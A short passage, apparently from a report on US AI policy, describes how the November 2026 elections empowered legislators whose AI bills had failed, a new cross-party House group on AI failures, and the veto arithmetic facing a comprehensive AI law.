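The elections of 3 November gave more power to several politicians whose proposals had failed. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, won a seat in the House. Fiefia won a seat in Utah's Senate and plans to bring back his bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

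*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte. It also describes a new cross-party group of more than two dozen House members that plans to investigate the causes of AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on its response. Moran is one of the group's leaders, so at least one person who wrote a shutdown bill will be among the first legislators to discuss the next incident.

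By 2 December Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. The new Democratic majorities will be able to pass one without Republican votes in the House, but Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 67 votes in a full Senate, where the Democrats will have 56.
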